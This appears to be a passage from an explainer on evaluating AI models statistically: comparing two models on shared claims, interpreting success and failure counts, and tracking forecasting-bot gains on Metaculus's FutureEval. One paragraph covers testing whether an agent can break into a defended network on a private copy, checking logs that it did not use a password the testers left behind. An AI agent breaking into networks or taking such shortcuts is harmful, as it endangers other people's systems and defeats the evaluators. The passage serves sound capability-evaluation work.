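Since both models answer the same claims, only the claims on which they differ help the company choose. Suppose both do well on 50 and badly on 20, and of the other 30, model A does well on 21 and model B on nine. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, so the company has fairly good evidence that model A is better. Staff should still read the logs of the failures, because a model that invents policy terms is more dangerous than one that leaves a reply unfinished. Comparability over time hardly matters here, because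 when new models come out, the company can choose another 100 claims and test both the new models and the one it previously preferred on them.

A safety team that wants to know whether an agent can break into a well-defended network should test it on a realistic private copy, since attacking a live network would put other people at risk. The team should give the agent a generous budget and a good scaffold, and help it past incidental obstacles. One success is enough to act on, provided the team confirms from the log that the agent broke in without using a password the testers had left behind.

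Failure is harder to interpret. The calculation that gives a lower bound on the success rate after a run of successes also gives an upper bound after a run of failures. After ten independent failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, and it takes 59 failures to lower that bound to 5%. Even then, the result applies only to that scaffold, budget and amount of help, so the team should report those conditions and not conclude that the agent lacks the ability.

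To measure how fast ability is growing, evaluators need many tasks and a way to compare results from different dates. For example, they can rerun old models on the new tasks or, if people can do those tasks in a reasonable time, make a new comparison with human performance.

In FutureEval, the bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Combining the margins of error for the two seasons puts the real gain between about 9 and 28 points, so they clearly improved, but how quickly is uncertain. From spring to summer they gained only one more point, which could easily be chance. Just under a hundred shared questions per season are enough to detect a large improvement within a year, but not a small one from one season to the next.

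The gain also reflects both better models and better scaffolds. Metaculus's *FutureEval* describes a separate leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt, which better measures the models themselves. In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of Metaculus's own fixed-prompt bots reached the top ten of the main tournament. Outside developers had probably found ways to get better forecasts from similar models. Someone who looked only at the gap between bots and professionals would have credited all of that improvement to the models.
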